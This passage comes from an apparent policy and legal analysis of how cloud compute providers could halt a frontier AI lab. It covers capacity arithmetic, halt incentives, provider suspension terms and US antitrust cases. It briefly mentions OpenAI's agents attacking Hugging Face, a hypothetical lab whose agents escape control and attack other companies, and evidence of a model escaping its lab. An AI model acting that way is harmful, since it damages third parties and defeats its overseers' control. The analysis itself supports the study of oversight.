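Suppose that provider B, which supplies 25 percent of the invented lab's capacity, rents half of that capacity from A. If A shuts down everything it owns that serves the lab, the lab loses 52.5 percent of its capacity and has 47.5 percent left. A alone can then push the mass service below its minimum.

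A may not know that it can stop the lab's work on machines rented through B. Its customer is B, and it may not know which of B's machines the lab is using. If A closes only the lab's own account, the machines rented through B keep running. If it cuts B off altogether, it also stops work for B's other customers. A more precise halt would need B's help, which would require two competitors to discuss a shared customer.

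### Moving to another provider

The outages all ended within a day, too soon for a lab to have moved a large workload to a new supplier. A halt could last much longer. Suppose A and B halt and leave the hypothetical service 15 points short. If the lab finds 3 points of usable capacity a week, the service will be back to full size after five weeks. The training run would remain stopped unless the lab found a single cluster that could hold it.

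Spare capacity is probably the main constraint. The SpaceX deal of May 2026 shows that a lab can get machines quickly if they are already installed and free. Particle.news' *Anthropic Taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 to Ease Claude Capacity Crunch* reports that Anthropic expected to move some of its serving work to the Memphis data centre within days and to have the whole site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power, within a month. But the site was available only because SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer one, as Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, explained in posts that Willison reproduces. A lab looking for machines during a halt might not find a finished data centre free, and 300 megawatts is less than a tenth of what Anthropic expected to have by the end of the year.

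Chip-specific software narrows the choice further. Suppose the invented lab had adapted its mass service only to the kind of chip that A and B use. If A halted, the lab would still have 60 percent of its capacity, but the service could use only B's 25 percent, so A's halt alone would stop the full service. A lab can avoid this only if it has adapted its software to several kinds of chip before the halt, as Anthropic has.

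Network design matters most for training. Musk's company had trouble using its own Memphis sites as one system, which a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by Goargula AI News (2026) attributes to differences in hardware, an ageing network and delays between campuses more than 10 miles apart. The announcement quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center* lists three types of Nvidia chip at Colossus 1 alone. Google did train its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but over its own network. A lab that lost its main cluster could not count on assembling another from spare machines at several companies.

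Moving the data is easier if the lab has prepared. Copying four terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take just under an hour. A petabyte of training data (a thousand terabytes) would take more than nine days. The greater danger is that a closed account locks the lab out of its files before it can copy them. Ordinary resilience planning therefore means keeping current copies of weights, checkpoints and essential data with a second supplier, and regularly testing that the service can run there. After the June 2025 outage, Cloudflare did much the same for the data store that had failed. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, by Robinson and Trautmann, describes how the company rebuilt it so that it would stay available.

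These precautions protect a lab's customers from accidents and are good practice for any large company. They also make a halt by a single provider less effective, and it would be hard to design precautions that protect customers without having this effect.

### Why a provider may not want to halt first

A provider considering a halt has to think about what its rivals will do. Suppose A and B both believe that the invented lab's mass service is dangerous, and that they can push it below its minimum only if both halt. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that halting costs a provider 4 units of profit, and that a provider gains 2 units of extra business if it keeps supplying while the other halts. Pushing the service below its minimum is worth 8 units to each provider in avoided harm, liability and bad publicity.

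| | B halts | B keeps supplying |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 4, B gains 2 |
| A keeps supplying | A gains 2, B loses 4 | No change for either |

If A halts alone, it loses money, B takes some of the business, and the service continues. Both would prefer to halt together, but each needs to be fairly confident that the other will halt. With these figures, A does better by halting only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to halt. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. A reliable promise from B would solve it, but a promise between competitors could also turn two separate halts into a joint one.

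A promise may not be enough if the providers care less about stopping the service. If success is worth only 5 units to each, halting together gains each 1 unit, while a provider that lets the other halt alone gains 2. Each then does better by continuing to supply, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the providers would need an enforceable commitment or an outside order to halt together. The risk of damages after a joint halt can have the same effect. In the original table, an expected legal cost of more than 2 units each is enough to make both keep supplying.

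A shortage of machines could make a lone halt cheaper for A than the table suggests. If other customers are waiting, A may be able to rent them the capacity it has taken from the lab, perhaps at a higher short-term price. B may also lack the spare machines to win the lab's business. The risk that the lab would cancel a long contract could still outweigh both advantages.

A provider that stops serving one lab might also recover some of its losses if it supplies or partly owns a rival, because users who lose one AI service can switch to another. After the September outages, ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* noted speculation that people had moved to ChatGPT when Claude and Grok failed and had overloaded it. OpenAI attributed the problem to a routing error, which gives that theory little support.

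Provider A has a stronger incentive to halt the hypothetical training run, because it can stop the run without help. A would lose 4 units and gain 8, so it would come out ahead even if B did nothing. Providers therefore have the least reason to act alone against a workload spread thinly over many sites, which a lone halt is also least likely to stop.

At least one provider has publicly claimed the right to act alone. In the posts about Colossus 1, Musk wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies taking the right steps to make their systems good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to reclaim the compute. Without that site, Anthropic would have lost only a small part of its capacity, so it would more likely have gone back to tighter usage limits than taken Claude offline.

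## One provider acting alone: contract terms and refusal to deal

If a provider acting alone halts a lab, its first legal problem will probably be its contract with the lab rather than antitrust law. The provider has usually promised to supply the lab for years and can suspend service only on grounds the contract allows.

### Published suspension terms

The large cloud providers publish standard terms for customers that have not negotiated their own. AWS's standard customer agreement (AWS, 2026) gives it wide grounds for a halt. AWS may suspend some or all of a customer's services, immediately upon notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, or could expose either to liability. A material breach of the agreement is also grounds for suspension.

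Microsoft's right to suspend service depends more on the customer's own misconduct. Its online subscription agreement, dated March 2019, mainly allows it to suspend customers who don't pay their bills or who breach the agreement or its acceptable use policy, and to suspend service to prevent unauthorised access to customer data. Under that policy, customers may not try to break into or disrupt any service, account or network. Microsoft now extends this rule to getting round the built-in instructions that restrict its AI models.

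Google gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy before suspending them, according to *Google Cloud Terms* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. An older Google clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts*, allowed automatic suspension in a security emergency. In September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Google added grounds for suspending customers that pose financial or behavioural risks, and in October it extended its usage restrictions to AI agents.

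Oracle's contract allows it to suspend a customer if it believes the customer is using its services to commit an illegal act, or if it believes there is a significant threat to the services or anything stored on them (Oracle, 2023). Its acceptable use policy also forbids using the services to damage property or injure anyone. These terms come from the agreement of Oracle's Bahamian company, and Oracle's American terms may differ.

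| Provider | Main grounds for a halt | Notice | Scope and duration | Cap on the provider's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk to anyone, possible liability, material breach | At the moment of suspension | Any or all services, with no stated time limit | 12 months' fees for the services concerned |
| Microsoft Azure | Breach of the agreement or its use policy, protection of customer data | In advance, unless urgent | The minimum necessary, while the need lasts | 12 months' payments, direct damages only |
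| Google Cloud | Uncorrected policy violation, security emergency | 24 hours to correct a violation | In an emergency, the minimum necessary (older wording) | 12 months' fees or $500, whichever is greater |
| Oracle | Significant threat to the services, illegal use, policy violation | In advance, when practicable | The affected part, where feasible | 12 months' payments under the order |

The figure for Google's cap comes from ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

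If a lab's agents attacked another company from a provider's machines, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, any of the four providers would have a good case for suspending the account. It would be much harder to use these terms to stop a training run that worries the provider but has harmed nobody. AWS could argue that the model poses a security risk to third parties. Microsoft and Google would have to identify a rule that the lab had broken, and their lists of prohibited uses cover misuse of a service more clearly than the development of a dangerous model.

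A provider has an even weaker case for suspending service if the dangerous work is running on someone else's machines. The security and misuse grounds concern what the customer does with the provider's own services, so provider B could not easily justify shutting down a lab's harmless customer-service system because of a training run at provider A. This also limits a joint halt, since each participant would need its own contractual reason to stop.

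A provider also has trouble knowing what a customer is doing. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except as necessary to run the services or comply with the law, so it may have to rely on network traffic, complaints from victims, or what the lab discloses.

The terms also differ on what happens to the lab's files. Oracle promises to keep a suspended customer's content available, which would let a lab copy its model weights and resume work elsewhere. AWS makes no such promise. It gives customers 30 days to retrieve their content after most terminations, but not after a termination for cause.

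### What the labs have negotiated

Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts, which may replace much of this standard wording. Under its published agreement, for instance, AWS can drop any customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Anthropic would have had little reason to accept that term in its ten-year contract with Amazon. Little is known about the suspension clauses in the labs' contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so outsiders cannot check whether those contracts would allow a provider to halt a lab.

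Specialist GPU clouds depend even more on individual contracts. CoreWeave reported in its 2025 prospectus that 96 percent of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, under which customers generally pay whether or not they use the capacity. Microsoft alone accounted for 62 percent of revenue. CoreWeave's standard terms are therefore a poor guide to what it could do to a lab. A company that depends so heavily on a few customers would also find it hard to suspend one of them.

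It is unclear whether SpaceX's contract with Anthropic supports Elon Musk's public claim that SpaceX may reclaim its machines. The termination right Anthropic has disclosed requires 90 days' notice, which is too long for an emergency.

### What a wrongful suspension could cost

Suppose a provider suspends 300 megawatts without good grounds, and the lab rents replacement capacity for three months. At the prices Cape Fear Advisors collected for short and long contracts, the lab would pay roughly $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion more than planned, assuming it could find the machines.

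A court would probably treat that extra cost as direct damage, which Microsoft's published terms allow a customer to recover up to the cap. AWS's terms exclude liability for the unavailability of its services, so a lab that had signed them might recover much less. Both companies also exclude lost profits and revenue, which could be the largest losses for a lab that had to turn away paying users.

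The caps are still high for customers of this size, since a lab that had paid its provider $5 billion over the previous year could claim up to $5 billion. A court may also refuse to apply the cap if the lab can prove more than a breach of contract. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for an ordinary breach. A lab would therefore try to show that the provider had set out to harm its business. Courts are reluctant to enforce advance waivers of antitrust damages, so the cap probably would not protect a provider that had broken the Sherman Act.

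A cap on damages does not protect the provider's future income, which it could lose if the suspension released the lab from its minimum spending commitments. A provider that is unsure of its grounds for suspending service has a strong reason to suspend as little as possible and restore service quickly, unless a statute excuses the breach.

### The freedom to choose customers

The starting point in US antitrust law is *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate, a soap maker, told dealers what prices to charge and refused to supply those that charged less. The government prosecuted it under the Sherman Act and lost. The Supreme Court held that a private business may decide for itself whom to deal with, and may announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell, provided it has no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly.

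Under that ruling, a compute provider can publish the conditions under which it will suspend a lab, such as evidence that a model has escaped the lab's control, and then apply them. Publishing them in advance also makes it harder for the lab to argue later that the provider invented a safety concern to hurt a competitor.

The provider loses this protection if it recruits others. In *United States v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1960), a drug maker persuaded wholesalers to stop supplying pharmacies that discounted its products, and the Supreme Court found an unlawful combination. Suppose provider B rents machines from provider A and supplies them to the lab. A runs a similar risk if it asks B to shut them off. A can cut off B under their contract, but if B agrees to stop serving the lab, A is no longer acting alone.

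Section 2 of the Sherman Act also limits a monopolist's freedom under Colgate to refuse to deal, but courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, the largest cloud provider, received about 30 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. A provider can be indispensable to one training run without being close to a monopoly in compute.

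The lab could propose a narrower market, such as capacity on Google's TPUs, if it had spent years adapting its software to those chips. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that customers locked into one brand of equipment might form a market of their own. Courts have since been cautious about that argument when buyers knew about the lock-in before they signed. A frontier lab that negotiated a multibillion-dollar contract would have trouble claiming that it did not know about the lock-in.

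### The exception for ending a profitable relationship

If a lab did prove monopoly power, it would rely on *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years the two companies sold a joint ticket for all four. Aspen Skiing then demanded that Highlands accept a smaller share of the revenue and, when Highlands refused, ended the joint ticket. It also refused to sell Highlands lift tickets to its mountains, even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years.

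The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands. Aspen Skiing had given up ticket sales and annoyed its own customers, and it offered no convincing business reason. The jury could infer that the company had accepted a short-term loss to weaken a smaller rival.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court placed that decision at or near the outer boundary of Section 2 liability. Verizon had allegedly delayed connecting rival telephone companies to its local network, despite a duty under telecommunications law to help them. The Court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had never chosen to sell this access, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was sacrificing profit to exclude rivals. The justices also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, turn judges into regulators of prices and terms, and push competitors into negotiations that could lead to collusion.

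Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proposed California Antitrust Legislation Could Significantly Broaden State’s Antitrust Law* that *Trinko* made refusal-to-deal claims hard to prove, and that a plaintiff now typically needs to show that the defendant ended a profitable relationship. The federal appeals court for the western states, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are based, added two more conditions in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The defendant's only conceivable purpose must have been to give up short-term gains in order to earn higher profits later by excluding competition, and it must already sell the same product to similar customers.

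A lab could meet some of these conditions more easily than Verizon's rivals could. Its provider chose to supply it, presumably at a profit, and sells compute to others. The dispute would be about the provider's purpose in cutting the lab off. If Google suspended a competing lab after finding that the lab's agents were attacking other customers, it would have an obvious reason to stop the attack even if the suspension gained Gemini no users, and the lab's claim should fail.

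Google's defense would look weaker if it kept running its own equally dangerous model, gave the freed TPUs to the Gemini team, or offered to restore service if the lab accepted a higher price. A long suspension after the lab had fixed the problem would also suggest a motive other than safety. A costly halt without a credible explanation resembles the sacrifice of short-term profit in Aspen Skiing. The provider therefore has reason to record its evidence before it acts and to state what the lab must do to get its service back.

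To claim that a provider had used monopoly power in compute to win the market for AI models, the lab would need to show more than harm to itself. It would normally have to show that the provider was close to monopolising AI models too, which would be difficult with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others all selling leading models.

### Compute as an essential facility

A lab might also argue that the provider controls an essential facility, something competitors cannot work without and cannot reasonably build themselves. The argument often draws on *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973). Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns tried to replace it with municipal systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The Supreme Court found that Otter Tail had used its control of transmission to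 keep its monopoly.

Lower courts developed this into a test. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court required the plaintiff to prove that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist refused to let the competitor use it, and that the monopolist could feasibly provide access. A lab that rents from several providers will usually fail the second requirement, since its own contracts show that alternatives exist. Its best case would involve a training run that only one cluster in the world could handle. Even then, it would have to show that it could not obtain a comparable cluster within a reasonable time.

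The essential-facilities doctrine is weak today. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it. Plaintiffs still plead it but seldom win. EU law can impose wider duties to supply on a dominant company. In the United States, a provider faces the greatest risk under the doctrine when its halt is most effective, because a lab that can easily continue elsewhere cannot call the provider essential.

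### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

The best-known test of a cloud provider's power to stop a customer arose from the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS. Since the previous November, by its own count, AWS had sent Parler more than 100 examples of posts that encouraged violence. It also reported that Parler had a backlog of 26,000 content complaints. On January 9, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the next night, and Parler went offline.

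Parler sued on January 11 and asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore service. It alleged that AWS had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by conspiring with Twitter, Parler's larger rival, to remove Parler from the market. It also claimed that AWS had broken their contract by not giving Parler 30 days to correct any breach, and that AWS had unlawfully interfered with Parler's relationships with its users.

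Parler's evidence of a conspiracy was mainly that AWS had signed a contract with Twitter in December 2020 and, Parler argued, tolerated violent posts on Twitter that it would not accept on Parler. AWS replied with sworn statements that it had not discussed Parler with Twitter and did not yet host Twitter's feed, so it could not have suspended it.

On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the injunction. She called Parler's antitrust evidence "dwindlingly slight" and found nothing to show that AWS and Twitter had acted together. Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores that weekend, but similar decisions made around the same time do not by themselves prove an agreement.

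The contract claim failed at this stage because Parler had not denied that it was in breach. The agreement then in force let AWS suspend or terminate immediately for a breach, and the 30-day period came from a different clause. AWS's current terms are a little more generous to customers. AWS can still suspend immediately, but it can terminate immediately for a breach only if the breach cannot be fixed or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of suspension.

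Rothstein also found that Parler had not shown enough irreparable harm, partly because it had admitted that money could compensate for much of its loss. She rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host the violent posts. Parler found another host and came back online in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension. In March it dropped the federal case and sued AWS in a Washington state court on other grounds, so no court gave a final ruling on the alleged conspiracy.

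The decision helps providers, but a halted lab could bring a stronger case than Parler's. Parler could not deny that its service hosted violent posts, whereas a lab might sincerely dispute that its model was dangerous. The lab could also argue that money could not make up for losing scarce computing capacity while it was racing its competitors. And it could more easily allege an anticompetitive motive, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer their own AI models, whereas AWS was not a social network.

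Parler did not bring a monopolisation claim, so the ruling did not test how *Aspen Skiing* or *Trinko* applies to a cloud company.

### California's new monopolisation statute

Before AB 1776, California law did not prohibit monopolisation by one company acting alone. Its main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, covered agreements between two or more parties. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cartwright Act* (2026), the bill's author counted California among only five states with this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

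The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1776* (2026), makes it unlawful to monopolise any part of trade, attempt to do so or maintain a monopoly. The plaintiff must prove "substantial market power", and only the state attorney general or a district attorney can sue. To use this provision, a lab halted by its provider would have to persuade one of them to act. The text would not change the lab's ability to bring its own claim under federal law.

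An earlier version of the bill would have removed much of the protection that *Trinko* gives a supplier. According to a California Legislature analysis, a plaintiff alleging a refusal to deal would not have needed to show that the defendant had ended an earlier relationship or had treated the plaintiff differently from others. Legislators dropped the provision, and Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action from Proposed Antitrust Single-Firm Conduct* (2026) concludes that the amendments brought the bill substantially closer to Section 2.

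The statute may still widen liability somewhat. Paul Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California’s Cartwright Act Passes Senate* (2026) notes that legislators left "substantial market power" undefined. The statute also instructs courts to treat federal decisions as instructive at most, and according to its findings, California has accepted claims against companies with lower market shares. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the statute covers a cloud company with 30 or 40 percent of a market, and that *Trinko* does not settle the case. No court has considered either argument.

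Some of the bill's supporters think it now achieves little. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that sponsored it, objected in *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* that the amendments could let a monopolist defend harm in one market by pointing to benefits in another. That could help a provider defend a halt, although public safety is not obviously a benefit to competition in any market.

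A narrower exception could matter more for emergencies. The new prohibition does not cover conduct that state or federal law requires or authorises and that a government agency supervises. A provider could rely on this exception to suspend a lab under a supervised government programme, but not to suspend one on its own judgment.

### The cost of a lawful halt

A provider acting alone has its strongest legal position when it suspends work on its own machines, for a reason its contract allows and on evidence it has assessed itself. It can question the lab, warn it, limit its use of certain machines or close its accounts. It can do all of this without consulting another provider, and discussing with a competitor what both should do would put its independence in doubt.

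The contract may even make the lab bear much of the immediate cost of a suspension. Oracle's published terms require customers to keep paying during a suspension, and AWS's terms hold them responsible for any fees AWS bills for that period. A lab that had lost billions of dollars of capacity would probably withhold payment and challenge the provider's grounds in court. Even if the provider won, it could spend years defending the case and have to disclose its internal messages about the lab.

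A cloud that resells Claude would also cut off its own customers if it stopped Anthropic's models on its machines, and others might hesitate to depend on a supplier that had shut down a major client. It could lose even more as a shareholder. If a halt reduced Anthropic's value by 5 percent from the offer price, Amazon would lose about $8 billion.

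## When separate halts become an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so a provider does not automatically break it by discussing a lab with competitors. But an agreement can exist without a contract or an explicit promise, and an understanding that three executives reach by text message can be enough. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices in Atlantic City, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit repeated the phrases courts have long used to describe an agreement, including "unity of purpose" and "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

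### Evidence of an agreement

The simplest proof of an agreement is direct evidence, such as an email in which provider A promises provider B that it will suspend a lab if B does the same. Outsiders seldom have such evidence when they sue, so courts also accept circumstantial evidence. This usually starts with parallel conduct, in which competitors do much the same thing at about the same time.

Parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement, because competitors often react to the same events in the same way. A company may even copy a rival deliberately, which lawyers call conscious parallelism, as long as the two have no understanding. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a suburban cinema near Baltimore asked several film distributors for new releases, and each refused. The distributors said they had business reasons to prefer the downtown cinemas. A jury believed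 them, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Several compute providers might similarly refuse the same lab without having an agreement.

A plaintiff therefore needs additional evidence, which courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit recognises at least three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the company's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or exchanged assurances. The first two prove less in a market with few sellers, where each company naturally considers how the others will respond. Few companies can supply compute on the scale a frontier lab needs, so a lab suing over a joint halt would probably have to rely heavily on the providers' messages and meetings.

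### Invitations and conditional promises

Competitors can also form an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients. He demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that had already played at his. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the letter with one another.

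The Supreme Court upheld the finding that the distributors had an agreement. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, but all of them could profit if they complied together. The Court added that it was enough for the distributors to know of an invitation to act together and go along with it.

Suppose provider A sends one email to both B and C saying, "This lab is dangerous, and we all need to cut it off." If both then cut the lab off, the email looks a lot like the Texas letter. An email that only describes what A has found is much easier to defend.

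*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) is even closer to a joint halt because it concerned suppliers that stopped serving particular customers. Toys "R" Us wanted toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, its low-priced rivals. The toy makers did not want to give up a growing source of sales, and some said they would agree only if their competitors did too. Toys "R" Us carried these assurances from one company to another. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had agreed among themselves.

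An invitation to act together that nobody accepts is not an agreement, so it does not violate Section 1. The FTC can still challenge it as an unfair method of competition. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had used a public earnings call to describe the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only major rival. A provider that publicly offers to halt a lab if its competitors join in would risk a similar challenge.

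### What a complaint must contain

A lab that sues over a joint halt must show that its claim deserves to proceed before it can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, to obtain the providers' internal messages. The Supreme Court set the standard for that showing in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone customers alleged that the large regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The customers relied mainly on the fact that the companies had not competed there, and the Court dismissed the case because each company could have made that choice for its own reasons.

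Under *Twombly*, a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to show that one is more likely than not. Later in the case the plaintiff must produce evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently, and then persuade a jury.

In an earlier Third Circuit case, *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), several finance companies had allegedly conspired to stop giving credit to a shared customer. The claim failed because their responses were too different to suggest a common plan. According to the court's later summary, over a year and a half some refused the customer's requests, some reduced its credit and others increased it. A lab would have a better case if three providers closed its accounts within two days, though a widely reported attack could explain that timing equally well.

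### A central company and the two hotel cases

Toys "R" Us was the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is a company that deals with several competitors, the spokes, and the rim is an understanding among those competitors. Without a rim, the hub has only a separate relationship with each competitor.

Two recent appeals concern hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had adopted the software at different times over about a decade. The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed to use the software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge dismissed that claim, and the guests dropped it on appeal, arguing instead that the hotels' separate licenses had together raised prices.

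The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because the licenses did not limit how the hotels competed. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what their guests like. The hotels all learn the same thing, but each still wants to win guests from the others. The court assumed the hotels had not agreed to buy the software together, and it noted that the guests had not accused Cendyn of sharing one hotel's confidential data with another. It warned that such sharing might change the analysis, and that hotels could still break the law by agreeing to follow nonbinding recommendations.

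Guests of the Atlantic City casino-hotels made that missing allegation. They claimed that each hotel continuously supplied private prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's software, which used them together with rivals' data to recommend room rates, and that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90 percent of the time. By their figures, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more.

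The Third Circuit found this suspicious because casino guests also gamble, which gives a casino hotel an extra reason to fill its rooms at low rates. A hotel that kept its rates high would risk losing guests unless it expected its rivals to do the same. In July 2026 the court reinstated the case, which a trial judge had dismissed for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The court held only that the guests had plausibly alleged a conspiracy, without deciding whether the hotels had conspired.

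In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Willkie describes a potential conflict between the Atlantic City and Las Vegas rulings. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* emphasises the alleged pooling of confidential data. The disagreement is probably narrower than it looks, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* points out that the Atlantic City ruling was the first by an appeals court to directly address how plaintiffs must describe such a conspiracy when it uses an algorithm.

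Critics think the Las Vegas ruling went too far. The American Antitrust Institute argues in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling would exempt competitors' use of the same pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, even though experts agree that the practice can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

These cases would matter if several providers hired the same security company to watch for dangerous AI activity. Suppose the company recommends that each provider suspend a lab, and each decides for itself whether to do so. *Gibson* would help the providers, and it binds the federal trial courts in California and Washington, where a lab would probably sue. The providers would be in a weaker position if they gave the company confidential information about their dealings with the lab, knowing that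 all of them would follow its advice. If they had agreed to follow the recommendations, the fact that the recommendations were optional would not help them much.

### When sharing information is illegal

An exchange of information between competitors can be evidence that they agreed on something else, such as a price or a refusal to supply. The exchange can also be a violation itself if it harms competition, even if they agreed on nothing else. The Third Circuit notes that such exchanges are not illegal per se. Courts consider how concentrated the industry is and what kind of information the companies shared.

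In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest prices they had offered to particular customers. They had not agreed to charge the same price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because the exchanges kept prices from falling as they otherwise would have. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court applied similar reasoning to oil companies that shared details of staff pay. The court was more concerned about current, specific and private data than about old, averaged or published data.

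Sharing facts about a dishonest customer is safer. Cement makers used to promise builders a fixed price for the cement needed on a particular job. Some builders signed contracts with several makers for the same job and took extra cement if the market price rose. The makers shared details of these contracts to catch those builders, and also shared information about customers who were slow to pay. In *Cement Manufacturers v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court found no violation, partly because the makers had no understanding about how to treat the customers they identified.

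This is probably the best precedent for a provider that wants to warn its competitors about a lab. The provider can share the internet addresses an attack came from, samples of malicious code and the weaknesses the attackers used. A 2015 statute that exempted some sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law might give it additional protection. It should leave out the price the lab pays, how much capacity it rents and when its contract ends, because none of that helps another company stop an attack. The provider's own plans for the lab are the riskiest thing to share, since a competitor could treat them as an offer.

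### Three providers and one lab

The hypothetical lab's mass service falls below its minimum only if provider A halts together with B or C. Suppose the lab loses control of AI agents that are using the service's machines to attack other companies.

| Time | What happens | Could a court infer an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | A finds the attack on its own machines and closes the lab's accounts | No |
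| Monday afternoon | A sends B and C its evidence and tells them it has halted the lab | Not from a factual warning alone |
| Tuesday morning | B finds the same activity on its machines, reviews it and halts the lab | Probably not |
| Tuesday evening | C, unaware of B's decision, tells A it will halt only if B does; A confirms that B has halted, and C follows | Yes, at least between A and C |
| Friday | All three agree to restore service the following Wednesday | Yes, among all three |

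A's decision on Monday looks independent, but the lab's lawyers could argue that it made no business sense unless A expected the others to follow, because A gave up revenue without stopping the service. A can answer that it wanted to stop an attack from its own machines and avoid liability to the victims, and that it could do both alone. Notes written before A contacted B or C would make that answer much more convincing.

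The warning on Monday afternoon gives the lab evidence that A contacted B and C. In Parler's case against Amazon, Amazon could swear that it had not discussed Parler with Twitter, but A can no longer make a similar statement about B and C. If the warning also asks B and C to halt, the lab can compare it to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, and a court might infer an agreement as soon as B halts.

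B has a strong defense if the warning was only factual. It examined its own machines, found an attack and reached its own conclusion. B's halt also pushes the service below its minimum. B may have been more willing to act because A had already halted, but a company is allowed to consider what a competitor has already done.

Tuesday evening is the first point at which a court could readily infer an agreement. By then C has made its decision depend on a competitor's, told another competitor so, and acted once it received the assurance it wanted. Some of the toy makers did the same through Toys "R" Us. C's halt is also hard to explain without an agreement, because the service was already below its minimum and C was giving up revenue for little further effect. C would need evidence of its own reason to halt, such as an attack from its machines.

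B might not be part of this agreement if A only repeated what B had already announced publicly, because B would have promised nothing. But a court could include B if it let A pass on a private assurance that B would keep the lab suspended. C could have avoided the problem by reading B's announcement and making its own decision without replying to A. The lab would have lost the same machines, but it would have had much weaker evidence of an agreement.

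The agreement on Friday is the clearest case, because promising not to resume before Wednesday means promising to withhold supply until then. It would be concerted action even if all three providers had halted independently. The lab might also detect the agreement without seeing any messages, since three separate reviews would be unlikely to end at the same hour. Each provider could instead tell the lab what to fix and restore service once satisfied, without telling the other two when it would resume.

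By Friday the providers could no longer argue that Section 1 did not apply to them, though whether the agreement was illegal would depend on the test the court applied.

### The class action against four labs

A case pending in California federal court may show how far public statements can prove an agreement to slow AI development. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs use AI in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

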